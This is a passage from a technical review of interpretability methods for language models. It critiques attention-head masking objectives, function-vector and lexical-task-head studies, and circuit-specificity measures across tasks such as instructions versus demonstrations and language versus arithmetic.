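| Heads closed | Retained loss | Forgotten loss | Retained minus forgotten |
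|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Example-reading head | 0.1 | 6.1 | −6.0 |
| Answer-producing head | 5.1 | 5.1 | 0.0 |
| Both | 5.1 | 6.5 | −1.4 |

The best mask closes only the example-reading head, as it should. Closing only the answer-producing head lowers the probability of the right answer from about 90% to 0.6% on both variants, but the objective stays at exactly 0, its value for the intact model, because the two losses rise by the same amount.

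The objective penalizes closing the answer-producing head only after the example-reading head is closed. By then the forgotten variant is already failing, so closing the second head raises its loss by only 0.4. The same change raises the retained variant's loss by 5.0, so the objective gets worse by 4.6.

This may not always be true. If closing both heads raised the loss on the forgotten variant to 11.1 instead of 6.5, the objective would be −6.0, the same as with only the example-reading head closed, so it would no longer favor keeping the shared head open. If the forgotten variant depended on the shared head more than the retained variant did, closing that head would improve the objective from the beginning. This could easily happen when one variant is harder than the other.

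In practice, all the gates move gradually and together. In the example, training that starts with both heads open should close the example-reading head first, since only that change brings an immediate gain, and the shared head should then stay open. With hundreds of heads whose effects differ slightly, some shared gates may begin to close before the forgotten variant fails. They can reopen later, but a nearly closed gate responds slowly to training because the sigmoid is almost flat there.

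### Why forgetting needs a limit

The loss on the forgotten variant has no upper bound, so training can keep raising it after the variant is broken. Suppose a mask has already reduced the probability of the right answer on the forgotten variant to 0.25%, a loss of 6. Another change would reduce it to 0.03%, a loss of 8, but would also raise the loss on the retained variant from 0.1 to 1.1. The objective would improve by 1, so training favors the change, even though it would cut the probability of the right answer on the retained variant from 90% to 33%.

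A mask can push the loss on the forgotten variant above that of random guessing, which is about 11.8 for Llama 3's vocabulary of roughly 128,000 tokens. To do this, it has to make the model favour wrong answers, so it may create a new behaviour instead of just removing an old one. Restricting the gates to between 0 and 1 limits the damage, but the objective sets no stopping point for training.

One solution is to cap the forgotten loss. With a cap of 3 (a probability of 5%), the objective in the two-head model would be −2.9 with only the example-reading head closed and 2.1 with only the answer-producing head closed. The cap would protect the shared head from the start, because the forgotten variant's failure could offset no more than 3 points of damage to the retained variant. Shared damage below the cap would still cancel. Counting the retained loss twice would also protect the shared head,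 since closing it would raise the objective from 0.1 to 5.1.

In experiments by Nam and colleagues, some masks badly damaged the retained variant on held-out tasks. An unlimited forgetting term could cause this, but so could masking heads that both variants need.

### Separate terms for breaking and keeping

An earlier method used separate terms for what to remove and what to keep. Bayazit, Foroutan and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Knowledge-Critical Subnetworks in Pretrained Language Models*, looked for small sets of weights that GPT-2 models need in order to express a group of related facts, such as "A house is a building". Each group had between 11 and 40 facts. The mask covered individual weights or whole neurons in the upper half of the network, and the loss had four parts:

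$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda_1 \mathcal{L}_{\text{suppress}} + \lambda_2 \mathcal{L}_{\text{other facts}} + \lambda_3 \mathcal{L}_{\text{ordinary text}} + \lambda_4 \mathcal{L}_{\text{sparsity}}$$

The suppression term is the KL divergence between the model's prediction for the missing word and a uniform distribution over the vocabulary. It reaches its minimum of 0 when every token is equally likely, so making the right word less likely than the others does not reduce it further. The two maintenance terms measure how far the masked model's predictions have moved from the original model's on unrelated facts and on ordinary text. The sparsity term keeps the set of removed weights small.

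The training objective therefore penalizes damage to the maintained abilities whether or not the target facts are already gone. Bayazit and colleagues tested how much each term matters by leaving out one at a time in GPT-2 small. The table gives the change in perplexity, which is the exponential of the average loss. A perplexity of 100 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 100 equally likely tokens.

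| Loss | Target facts | Other facts | Ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four terms | +378 | +1.6 | +0.5 |
| Without maintenance of other facts | +21,141 | +1,698 | +0.2 |
| Without maintenance of ordinary text | +260 | +9.0 | +25.9 |
| Without suppression | −7.2 | −3.2 | +0.2 |

Without the term for other facts, the mask suppressed the target facts far more strongly, but it did so by breaking the model's recall of facts in general. Another term preserved the model's ability to handle ordinary text. This is a real example of the danger in the two-head model, where the mask removes a shared ability because doing so also removes the intended one.

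It also shows that maintenance protects only the behavior it covers. Contrastive head gating maintains only the retained variant, so a mask that keeps the instruction prompts working may still close heads that handle long contexts or repeated formats. A third dataset of long, repetitive prompts with no rule to infer could help protect these heads.

With all four terms, the masks were fairly precise. Across seven groups of facts, removing about 1.4% of the weights that the mask covered raised perplexity on the target facts by 591, compared with 24 for the same number of random weights. Perplexity on other facts didn't rise. The masks also suppressed the target facts in 20 phrasings that weren't used in training. Masks over neurons were less precise and raised perplexity on other facts by 22, more than removing random neurons did.

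However, different sets of weights can produce precise effects. When Bayazit and colleagues trained masks for the same facts with different seeds, the average Jaccard index between the sets of removed weights was only 3–4%, compared with about 0.6% for random sets of the same size. Removing only the weights common to three masks raised perplexity on the target facts by just 8, compared with 379 for a typical single mask. Removing every weight selected by any of the three raised it by 1,984, but also raised perplexity on other facts by 45. So the weights shared between runs aren't necessarily the essential part of the mechanism.

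### Limiting a difference between two continuations

Another option is to keep the subtraction but limit its reward. Liu and Chu (2026) did this in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* to find heads responsible for contextual entrainment, a model's tendency to assign higher probability to text just because it has already appeared in the prompt. For example, if the prompt contains "Paris is part of France" followed by a question about which country Tokyo is in, the model becomes more likely to repeat the sentence about Paris.

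Their contrast is between two continuations of the same prompt instead of two task variants. Let $L_c$ be the average log-probability per token of the sentence from the context, and $L_r$ that of the answer the model gives when the context is absent. The mask turns each head on or off to minimise

$$\text{softplus}(L_c - L_r) + \alpha \, \text{KL} + \lambda \, (\text{share of heads turned off})$$

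where $\text{softplus}(z) = \ln(1 + e^z)$. The KL term keeps the model's predictions close to the original ones on prompts without the context. The softplus is large when the model prefers the repeated sentence and levels off near 0 when it prefers its own answer.

Liu and Chu added the softplus because further changes harm the model once it prefers its own answer. The softplus gradually reduces the pressure to separate the two continuations, whereas they say that optimisation halts at that point. The pressure is at half its maximum when the continuations are equally likely, 12% when the model's own answer leads by 2, and 0.7% when it leads by 5.

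The softplus shrinks the reward for further forgetting to almost nothing, so it would prevent the bad trade described earlier, provided that another term protects the retained variant. It wouldn't solve the problem of shared heads, because closing the answer-producing head in the two-head model leaves the difference between the losses at 0, and any function of that difference is therefore unchanged. Liu and Chu's loss relies on the KL term to penalize this kind of damage.

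They trained a separate mask for each of 16 types of fact, such as which country a city is in, using six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They also listed the heads that at least eight of the 16 masks turned off. These shared heads made up 2–4% of each model's heads. Below, entrainment is the increase in the repeated sentence's average log-probability when it appears in the prompt, and all figures are averages over the six models.

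| Heads turned off | Entrainment | Accuracy without context | Accuracy with context |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.02 | 77.5% | 60.7% |
| Random heads | 2.01 | 73.4% | 58.8% |
| Mask for each type of fact | 0.05 | 70.7% | 62.1% |
| Shared heads | 1.11 | 75.2% | 64.5% |

The separate masks almost eliminated entrainment but reduced accuracy without context by about 7 points, more than turning off random heads did. So even with a softplus and a KL term, the masks removed something the model needed. Turning off the shared heads was a better compromise because it reduced entrainment about half as much but lost much less accuracy. Requiring agreement across tasks seems to have excluded some of the heads that the separate masks turned off harmfully. Liu and Chu conclude that turning off the shared heads barely hurts performance. This is fair for the models trained to follow instructions but less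 so for the base version of Gemma-2-9B, where accuracy without context fell by almost 9 points.

### Gating MLP blocks and using a margin

Contrastive head gating has no gates for MLP blocks, so it can't find a sub-task that an MLP block performs. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) adds these gates to find the units that determine whether a model answers a question or outputs a response such as "I don't know". It contrasts answerable with unanswerable questions in ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters.

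For each question $x$, they measured a margin $\Delta(x)$, which is the highest logit of any token that could begin an answer minus the highest logit of any token that could begin an expression of uncertainty, such as "Unfortunately". A positive margin means the model leans towards answering. Its sign matched what the model did in full responses 97.6% of the time. The gates minimise

$$-\frac{1}{B} \sum_{x} s_x \, \Delta(x \mid G) \; - \; \lambda \sum_{g} \text{clip}(g, -4, 4)$$

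where $B$ is the number of questions in a batch, $s_x$ is 1 for answerable questions and −1 for unanswerable ones, and $g$ is a gate on the stretched scale. The first term raises the margin on answerable questions and lowers it on unanswerable ones. The penalty appears only once, outside the contrast, so it doesn't cancel. Nguyen and colleagues could therefore use the same three fits as in the original method and see which gates resist the pressure.

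To save computation, they trained gates only for the 72 to 87 units whose contributions to the margin differed most between the two kinds of question, and left the rest open. They accepted a unit only if it had the same role in at least eight of ten runs. The resulting circuits contained between 2% and 12% of each model's heads and MLP blocks. About a quarter of the selected units were MLP blocks, which a mask over heads alone would have missed.

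The circuits were also stable when training started with four times as many candidates. In three models, the resulting circuits had a Jaccard index of at least 0.92 with the originals. Part of this stability probably comes from the initial ranking, because leaving most units open reduces the number of alternative circuits that training can produce. The ranking could also exclude a unit that matters only in combination with others.

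The margin loss has no limit either. Lowering the margin of one unanswerable question from −10 to −15 counts as much as lowering five others from 0.5 to −0.5, although only the second change corrects any decisions. A softplus on each question's margin would reduce this problem.

Nguyen and colleagues call the units that stay open under pressure to close "commitment-promoting" and those that stay closed under pressure to open "abstention-promoting". They point out that these names are easy to misread. In their example, a unit adds 0.3 to the margin on answerable questions and 1.5 on unanswerable ones. It pushes the model towards answering in both cases, but the method labels it abstention-promoting because its contribution is larger on the unanswerable questions, where a lower margin reduces the loss.

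Removing the commitment-promoting units made the margin much worse at separating the two kinds of question, so the units do carry relevant information. But removing them also made the models switch from abstaining to answering on 32% of the test questions and from answering to abstaining on only 3%, the opposite of what the units' name suggests.

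## A test case: following instructions and learning from examples

A model can often work out what task to perform from either an instruction or demonstrations. Nam and colleagues used contrastive head gating to test whether it relies on different attention heads in the two cases. They found that a model can often lose one ability and keep the other. Researchers using other methods have found anything from mostly separate heads to mostly shared ones, and much of the disagreement seems to come from how each method picks its heads.

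### Training on five tasks and testing on the sixth

The experiment used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and six word tasks: giving antonyms, capitalizing words, naming a country's capital, translating English into French, putting verbs in the past tense, and forming plurals. Nam and colleagues trained each mask on five tasks and tested it on the sixth. They trained some masks to preserve the model's performance on instruction prompts and disrupt it on prompts with ten examples, and trained others to do the reverse.

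The forgetting carried over to the new task in both directions. For plurals, each mask reduced accuracy from 98% to 0% on the format it was supposed to break. Since training never involved plurals, the masks must have disrupted something that several tasks rely on.

Retention was less reliable. The mask for keeping demonstrations lowered accuracy on them only from 98% to 92%, but the mask for keeping instructions lowered accuracy on those from 98% to 21%. Nam and colleagues call the second drop more modest than the collapse to zero, which is generous for a loss of 77 points. They count three of the six held-out tasks as robust when the mask keeps instructions and four when it keeps demonstrations:

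| Held-out task | Robust when keeping instructions | Robust when keeping demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Antonyms | No | No |
| Capitalizing | No | Yes |
| Capital cities | Yes | No |
| English to French | Yes | Yes |
| Past tense | Yes | Yes |
| Plurals | No | Yes |

Only the translation and past-tense tasks are robust in both directions. For these two, there is fairly good evidence that some heads matter to one format and not the other, since a mask that just did general damage would tend to break the more fragile format both times. The antonym task is robust in neither direction, which is awkward because Nam and colleagues use it as their example to motivate the method.

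They suggest that the failures occur because some heads help both to understand a task and to perform it. Holding out a task could also cause the failures. A head that helps only with plurals makes no difference to the five training tasks, so nothing in training favors keeping its gate open. One could check this by adding plurals to the training set and testing the mask on new nouns. If accuracy with instructions then stayed near 98%, the original drop would be weak evidence for shared heads.

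### Missing controls

Nam and colleagues don't report results for random masks that close the same number of heads. Those results would show how easily accuracy on each format falls when heads are closed. If random masks also reduced accuracy on plural instructions to about 21%, the low score would reflect how many heads were closed rather than which ones.

They also don't analyse the wrong answers, although an accuracy of 0% is suspiciously low. A model that ignored the ten examples would probably still get a few answers right. With no examples or instructions, the same model averaged 11% on the wider set of tasks that Davidson and colleagues used. The masks may therefore be pushing the model towards wrong answers, which the contrastive objective rewards. If the masked model completes "cow" with "cow" or "milk", it plausibly can no longer apply the rule but can still produce a sensible word.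 If it produces a line break or another "Q:", the mask has probably damaged its handling of the format.

The other 0% is just as puzzling because the instruction prompt includes an example. With the mask for keeping demonstrations, the model formed plurals correctly 92% of the time after ten examples, but never after an instruction and one example. If it could still learn from examples, that one should have helped at least occasionally. The masked model may need several examples, or the mask may depend on some other difference between the prompts, such as their length. Testing the same mask on prompts with one, three and five examples and no instruction would help to distinguish these explanations.

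### Comparing function vectors

Davidson and colleagues studied the same two abilities with function vectors. These are the vectors that Todd and colleagues built by summing the average outputs of a few heads and then used to make a model perform a task. The procedure selects the heads that have the largest average effect over many tasks when patched into an uninformative prompt $\tilde{p}$, such as one with shuffled answers:

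$$\text{effect}(a) = P(y \mid \tilde{p},\ a := \bar{a}_t) - P(y \mid \tilde{p})$$

Here $\bar{a}_t$ is the average output of head $a$ at the last token of informative prompts for task $t$, and $y$ is the right answer. If the patch raises the probability of "slow" as the antonym of "fast" from 10% to 13%, the effect is 3 percentage points.

Davidson and colleagues extended this procedure to instructions, using uninformative text of similar length in place of the shuffled examples. They applied both versions to 50 datasets and kept the top 20 heads for each format. In the best models, adding an instruction-derived function vector about a third of the way through the network raised accuracy on a bare question from below 20% to above 50%. These vectors were less effective when the prompt contained ten shuffled examples.

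The two lists of 20 heads had 7 in common in both the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-3B, and 4 in common in both versions of Llama-3.1-8B. Davidson and colleagues conclude that the formats mostly engage different heads. This fits the lists, but the overlap is also far above chance. Two random sets of 20 would share an average of 0.6 heads in the 3B models, which have 672 heads, and 0.4 in the 8B models, which have 1,024.

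A fixed list length may also exaggerate the separation. The strongest heads had much larger effects with demonstrations than with instructions, which suggests that the model spreads its processing of instructions over more heads. If so, a list of 20 heads covers less of the instruction mechanism than of the demonstration mechanism.

### Which heads help with the other format?

A better test measures how much each list helps with the other format. The table shows the average effect of patching one head, in percentage points of probability.

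| Model | Demonstration heads on demonstrations | Instruction heads on demonstrations | Instruction heads on instructions | Demonstration heads on instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.39 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 2.56 | 0.41 | 0.72 | 0.27 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.36 | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.10 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.47 | 0.37 | 0.67 | 0.19 |

In every model, instruction heads help more with demonstrations than demonstration heads help with instructions. Davidson and colleagues infer that a model follows instructions partly with heads that play a minor role in learning from examples, and that the heads most important for learning from examples are less useful for instructions.

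However, the asymmetry depends on the scale. The best heads for demonstrations have much larger effects than the best heads for instructions, so the same number of percentage points is a smaller share of the effect with demonstrations. Instruction heads have 16–25% of the effect that demonstration heads have on demonstrations, while demonstration heads have 28–50% of the effect that instruction heads have on instructions. By this relative measure, the asymmetry is reversed in all four models.

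Davidson and colleagues consider whether effects are just larger with demonstrations, and reply that the median head has a larger effect with instructions. But the median effect is at most about a thousandth of a percentage point, so it is a poor guide to the size of the top heads' effects.

They also built mixed function vectors, choosing the heads with one format and recording their average outputs on the other. Accuracy usually fell less when they recorded instruction heads on demonstrations than when they recorded demonstration heads on instructions. The exception was the test with shuffled examples in the base models. Control vectors built from the heads with the smallest effects, or from those with the most negative effects, did not raise accuracy above the baseline, so the choice of heads matters. But the asymmetry could arise because outputs recorded on demonstrations carry a stronger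 signal, whichever format is used to choose the heads.

Another experiment added both function vectors at once, which usually raised accuracy more than adding either one alone. This is only weak evidence that the two vectors carry complementary information, because adding the same vector twice worked about as well in some models and tests. At least part of the benefit must therefore come from adding a larger vector in roughly the right direction.

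Treating the heads behind a function vector as a single mechanism is also risky. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) reports that some of these heads raise the correct answer's score while others lower it, and that the same head can do either depending on the task. One head that lowered the score did so almost entirely through what it read from the answers in the demonstrations. Finding the same head on both lists therefore doesn't show that it does the same job in both formats.

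### Heads that name the task

In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (April 2026), Yang, Li and colleagues found much more sharing. They looked for heads whose outputs describe the task in words by multiplying each head's output by the unembedding matrix and inspecting the ten highest-ranked tokens. On antonym prompts, some heads produced "opposite" or "reverse". On prompts about capital cities, one head produced "cities" whether the prompt asked for Japan's capital directly or gave examples such as "Korea: Seoul".

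Yang and colleagues call these lexical task heads. A head qualifies for a format if, on at least 10% of the prompts in that format, at least one of its top ten tokens matches a word on a list describing the task. Across 17 tasks in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an average of 73% of a task's lexical task heads were common to instructions and examples. These heads were mostly different from the top 20 heads for function vectors.

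The definition is loose, since a head can qualify even if it fails to name the task on 90% of prompts. It also guarantees some similarity between the heads' outputs, because both formats use the same list of words. An instruction often contains one of those words, so a head might produce "opposite" just by copying it from the prompt. Copying can't explain the results with examples, because nothing in "narrow: wide, avoid: confront" mentions opposites. A head that produces the word there must reflect something the model has inferred.

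Patching provides stronger evidence that the two formats produce a common signal. Yang and colleagues averaged the heads' outputs over many prompts, amplified them, and inserted them into bare prompts such as "Japan:". Outputs from examples and from several wordings of the instruction raised accuracy by similar amounts. Outputs from a related task, such as naming a country's currency, did not have the same effect, even though the two tasks share some of these heads. The effect ranged from about 10% of task performance on some tasks to 90% on others, so the model must also represent tasks in other ways.

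Yang and colleagues also identified retrieval heads, whose outputs contain the answer itself, such as "Tokyo". Amplifying the lexical task heads made more retrieval heads produce the right answer and increased the support each gave it. This suggests that lexical task heads specify what to look up and retrieval heads then find it. They report that the two formats share retrieval heads as well.

Some prompts may work better than others because they produce stronger outputs from the lexical task heads. In 14 of the 17 tasks, accuracy rose with the size of these outputs as the researchers added examples. Replacing the outputs on failed prompts with amplified averages from successful prompts corrected some of the errors. The two formats can therefore share a mechanism and still differ greatly in accuracy.

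### Why the selection rule matters

The findings of Davidson and colleagues and Yang and colleagues are compatible because the two groups looked for different properties. Patching selects heads that can restore a missing task by themselves, whether or not their outputs resemble words, while the lexical method selects heads based on their outputs. Patching also averages over tasks, whereas the lexical method selects heads for each task separately.

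In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) show how much the selection rule can matter even within one experiment. They presented seven relations, including antonyms, through examples in English, examples in another language, and multiple-choice questions. They ranked heads both by the effect of patching and by how consistently each head's outputs grouped prompts by relation regardless of format. In four models, the two lists of 20 heads had only 0, 1, 1 and 4 heads in common.

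Opiełka and colleagues also took vectors from both kinds of head on antonym prompts in each format and added them to a prompt that mixed antonyms with French translations. For "salty", the function vector from English examples promoted "sweet", the one from French examples promoted French words, and the one from multiple-choice questions promoted an opening bracket. Vectors from the consistent heads promoted "sweet" in all three cases, but they could hardly make the model start a task that the prompt didn't already suggest.

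This experiment didn't include instructions, so it can't show whether the consistent heads are shared between instructions and examples. But it shows that function vectors can carry information about the format along with the task. Finding different function-vector heads for two formats is therefore weak evidence that the model has no shared representation of the task. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that their methods can't rule out a shared representation.

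### Two routes into a shared stage

A model could use separate heads to process instructions and examples, then shared heads to produce the answer. In the antonym task, some heads might infer the rule from the ten pairs while others process the instruction. Either group could then cause the lexical task heads to write something like "opposite", which would cause the retrieval heads to retrieve "slow". A contrastive mask could disable one route but not the other, even though both depend on the same later heads.

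Some of the evidence fits this account. Davidson and colleagues found that heads common to both lists tended to be in later layers, where their outputs were also more alike across formats. Yang and colleagues also expect the first stage to differ, because examples only imply the task while an instruction states it.

But it isn't clear that the function-vector heads feed the lexical task heads. The two groups might work in parallel, each able to influence the answer directly. Opiełka and colleagues raise a similar question about their two groups, which are in similar layers. The consistent heads may detect the relation before the others act on it, or they may just be a backup.

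Combining the methods could test this. The table compares the two accounts' predictions for antonyms. "Demonstration heads" are the heads that a contrastive mask closes to make the model fail on the ten-example prompt.

| Intervention | Separate routes into a shared stage | Parallel mechanisms |
|---|---|---|
| Close the demonstration heads | Lexical task heads write "opposite" less strongly with ten examples, but not with an instruction | Lexical task heads still write "opposite" with ten examples |
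| Then restore the lexical task heads' usual outputs | The model gives antonyms again | Little changes |
| Close the lexical task heads instead | Both formats fail | Each format can still succeed through other heads |

The second intervention should use the outputs at their normal strength, because amplified outputs can induce a task in a bare prompt and so might restore the antonyms whichever account is correct. Outputs from the plural task should not restore the antonyms. The third intervention is harder to interpret, since backup heads could preserve the model's performance even if the lexical task heads normally matter to both formats. Path patching from the demonstration heads to the lexical task heads would test the proposed connection more directly.

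Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct would be a good model for these tests because Davidson et al. and Yang et al. both studied it. The first step would be to check whether the masks close any lexical task heads. If the two formats share a later stage, a mask that closes many of these heads should harm the format it is supposed to keep. Such harm might explain why the antonym task failed in both directions in the original experiment.

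## How specific a subgraph is, and how the choice of unit and method changes it

If removing a set of heads makes the model fail on an antonym task with ten examples in the prompt, those heads may infer the rule from the examples, or they may do something that almost every prompt depends on. To call them a sub-circuit for inferring the rule, we have to show that removing them harms that sub-task more than others. Neither faithfulness nor a drop in accuracy on the task itself tests this.

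### The specificity gap

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, measure this with a specificity gap. Let $\Delta_A^B$ be the fall in accuracy on task $A$, in percentage points, after ablating the circuit for task $B$. With $n$ tasks,

$$\text{gap}_A = \Delta_A^A - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{B \neq A} \Delta_A^B$$

Suppose ablating the antonym circuit lowers accuracy on antonyms by 60 points, and ablating the circuits for five other tasks lowers it by 20 points on average. The gap is then 40 points. A gap near zero means that ablating the other circuits lowers antonym accuracy about as much as ablating the antonym circuit does.

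The formula compares different circuits on the same task, so the result doesn't depend on some tasks being easier to disrupt than others. Circuit size still affects it, because removing a large circuit tends to reduce performance on every task.

Li and Subramani studied five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. The six tasks were two-digit addition, true-or-false logic, sentences like the one about John and Mary, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and an easy and a hard set of school science questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they scored every unit and kept the top 10%. A task's circuit was the set of units that ranked in the top 10% in at least half of the examples. They then set those units to zero and measured accuracy on 200 other examples.

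They did this with heads and MLP blocks as the units, and again with individual neurons inside the MLP blocks. They scored the units with both EAP-IG and relevance patching (RelP). RelP multiplies the same difference in activation by a modified gradient that treats some nonlinear steps as constants.

Besides the gap, they measured reuse, the average share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit. If an example's circuit has 70 units and 62 of them are in the task's circuit, that example's share is 89%. As a control, they ablated the same number and type of units, chosen at random from outside the circuit. The last column shows how much more accuracy the model lost when they ablated the circuit than when they ablated the control units, as a share of its original accuracy.

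| Units | Scoring method | Median reuse | Average specificity gap | Extra harm over control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points | 56% |
| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points | 11% |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points | 49% |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points | 50% |

Heads and MLP blocks recur across examples but are hardly specific to a task, while neurons are task-specific but rarely recur. The choice of ablation doesn't explain this difference, since with mean ablation instead of zero ablation, the EAP-IG gaps were 1.6 points for heads and MLP blocks and 36.1 points for neurons.

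This is partly because MLP blocks are large. Each one in Gemma-2-2B has 9,216 neurons, so two tasks can use the same block but different neurons within it.

Circuit size doesn't explain the specificity of the neurons either. In Gemma-2-2B, the circuit for the hard science questions had only about 170 neurons, compared with about 6,900 for the colour questions. Ablating the hard science circuit still reduced the model's accuracy on the hard science questions by more than half, while ablating another task's circuit reduced it by less than a third on average.

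### What recurs and what matters

High reuse is weak evidence that a circuit performs the task. Li and Subramani also examined OLMo-2-1B at several points in training and found that reuse was highest within the first 32 billion of about 4 trillion tokens, when the model was still near chance on four of the six tasks. So the same units can evidently score highly on every example before the model has learned the task.

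Conversely, units can still be important when reuse is low. The clearest example is a test on Gemma-2-2B that used features from sparse autoencoders as the units. Sparse autoencoders are networks trained to express a model's activations as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary. These features behaved much like neurons. Their average gap was 28.3% of the model's original accuracy, compared with 29.7% for neurons and −0.2% for heads and MLP blocks. Average reuse was 17.3% for features and 9.4% for neurons, and most of that difference came from addition.

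On the sentences about names, 256 features recurred in at least half of the examples, but ablating them left accuracy at 100%. Ablating the top 10% of features for each sentence instead made the correct name at least 160,000 times less likely. The second test removed far more features, so the comparison isn't entirely fair. Still, it is plausible, as the researchers suggest, that the recurring features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name vary with the names. If so, a rule that keeps only recurring units would discard the part of the mechanism that produces the answer.

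### Ablating most MLP blocks at once

The 0.7-point gap is less surprising given what the EAP-IG circuits contain. In the two Gemma models, MLP blocks made up 93.5% and 98.5% of the average circuit. The circuits in Gemma-2-2B contained roughly 19 to 24 of its 26 MLP blocks. Heads outnumbered MLP blocks in most of the Llama and Qwen circuits, but the addition circuit in Llama-3.2-3B still included all 28 MLP blocks.

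A model that has lost nearly all its MLP blocks will probably fail at almost any task. Once accuracy has collapsed, removing a task's own circuit cannot do more damage than removing another task's circuit, so the gap between the two will be close to zero even if some units in the circuit are specific to the task.

This also undermines the control, because the addition circuit in Llama-3.2-3B contains every MLP block, so a random set drawn from outside it can't include any. The extra harm of 56% in the table may therefore partly reflect the difference between removing MLP blocks and removing heads.

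The RelP results suggest that the gap depends on how many MLP blocks the circuit contains. In the Gemma models, RelP circuits contained at most about half of the MLP blocks, and the average gap was 13 points. In the Llama and Qwen models, they usually contained more than half, and the gap was about zero. But with only five models, other differences between them could explain this.

### What is left after subtraction

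Li and Subramani also directly tested the idea behind subtracting circuits. For each pair of tasks, they took the heads and MLP blocks that appeared in every example's circuit and divided them into those shared by both tasks and those found in only one. They ablated each set separately.

Ablating the shared units did the most damage on every task except addition. Ablating units found only in one task's circuit usually harmed the other tasks at least as much as that task. For logic, names and colours, it harmed the units' own task little more than ablating random units did. Li and Subramani suggest that these units may be noise from the scoring method, or may be relevant but unable to support the task without others. The fixed cut-off could be one source of this noise.

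Addition was the exception, since ablating the units found only in its circuit removed 95% of accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks. MLP blocks may account for this too. In Llama-3.2-3B, an average example's circuit had all 28 MLP blocks for addition but 17 for the hard science questions, so subtracting one circuit from the other would probably leave ten or more MLP blocks. Some of these may well do arithmetic, but removing ten blocks is a very coarse way to isolate it.

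The scoring method affected which units ended up in a circuit even more than the task did. The EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had an average Jaccard index of 0.23, while the EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an average of 0.56. Two random sets that each contain a tenth of the units would have an index of about 0.05. A researcher who found the demonstration circuit with one method and the instruction circuit with the other could see a large difference even if the model used the same heads for both tasks.

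### Grammar, facts and arithmetic

The measured overlap between two tasks changes when researchers count connections instead of whole blocks. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* used EAP-IG to find circuits of edges in five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. The researchers wanted to know whether language models process language separately from reasoning and world knowledge, as neuroscientists have argued the human brain does. Five of their tasks were about linguistic form, such as subject–verb agreement and forming the plural of an invented word, and five used language for something else, such as naming capitals or tracking objects. For each task, they took the smallest circuit with a faithfulness of at least 0.85.

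Circuits for different tasks overlapped little. The median Jaccard index was 0.15 for pairs of tasks about linguistic form, 0.11 for pairs of other tasks, and 0.11 for mixed pairs. These values are well above the roughly 0.01 expected from random circuits of the same size, but they don't show that linguistic form has its own distinct set of edges.

Every circuit still included every MLP block, and most edges common to all the circuits ran between MLP blocks. The researchers call this shared network an MLP backbone. Two tasks can therefore depend on the same MLP blocks but use mostly different connections between them. Excluding the backbone lowered the median index only from 0.11 to 0.10, so other edges also contributed to the overlap.

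Running each circuit on the other tasks gave more support for a division between the two kinds of task. Median faithfulness on a different task of the same kind was 0.11 for tasks about form and 0.14 for the others. It was only 0.01 and 0.05 in the two directions across kinds. When the researchers grouped tasks by which circuits could perform them, all the tasks about form fell into one group. The division was even clearer with circuits made of heads and MLP blocks, or of individual coordinates of their outputs. However, a typical circuit recovered very little of the model's performance on another task, even within its own group.

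Circuits made of heads and MLP blocks also overlapped little for most pairs of tasks, which is hard to reconcile with the overlap of 0.56 that Li and Subramani found. The studies used different tasks, mostly different models and different rules for choosing a circuit's size, so it isn't clear what caused the disagreement.

Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, came closer to a contrast between task variants. One task was to calculate an expression such as "2 * 12 + 3", and another was to write the same expression in words without calculating it, so the values stayed fixed while the operation changed. They studied five models and included the top 2.5% of edges in each circuit.

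The circuits for calculating with digits and with number words were similar and worked almost equally well on each other's inputs. Those for calculating an expression and for writing it out overlapped much less, so the required operation seems to matter more than the symbols in the prompt. The transfer results are less tidy. These are the faithfulness scores for three of the circuits in Qwen3-8B:

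| Circuit | On calculation | On writing out | On subject–verb agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation | 0.60 | 0.40 | −0.01 |
| Writing out | 0.48 | 0.98 | 0.10 |
| Subject–verb agreement | 0.24 | 0.06 | 1.13 |

The circuit for writing out an expression recovered 80% as much of the calculation task as the calculation circuit did, although writing out requires no arithmetic. Kisako and colleagues attribute this to unnecessary edges. A fixed 2.5% of edges may be more than the model needs for writing out, and the extra edges could help with calculation. Transfer fell when they instead used the smallest circuit with faithfulness above 0.85 for each task. How specific a circuit looks therefore depends partly on the size the researcher allows.

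The separation between language and arithmetic is also uneven. Kisako and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of circuit are largely dissociated and don't interact causally. The calculation circuit was indeed useless for agreement, but the agreement circuit recovered 40% as much of the calculation task as the calculation circuit did. In Llama-3.1-8B, the circuit for naming a word's category recovered 59% as much. The result varies between models, since none of the three circuits for grammar and word meaning in Gemma-2-2B scored above 0.09 on calculation. An MLP backbone could explain the partial transfer. To test this, one could keep only the edges that all the circuits share and measure how much of the calculation task they recover.

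Another test shows the risk of assuming that a model divides a task as a person would. To calculate "6 + 2 * 5", a person has to start by recognising that the multiplication comes first. In Qwen3-8B, the circuit for identifying the first operation scored 0.57 on its own task but only 0.24 on calculation. The calculation circuit scored 0.36 on identifying the first operation. Kisako and colleagues suggest that models may compute several terms at once or rely on memorised patterns instead of working through an expression step by step. If so, researchers searching for the sub-circuit that decides the order of operations would be looking for something that calculation doesn't use.

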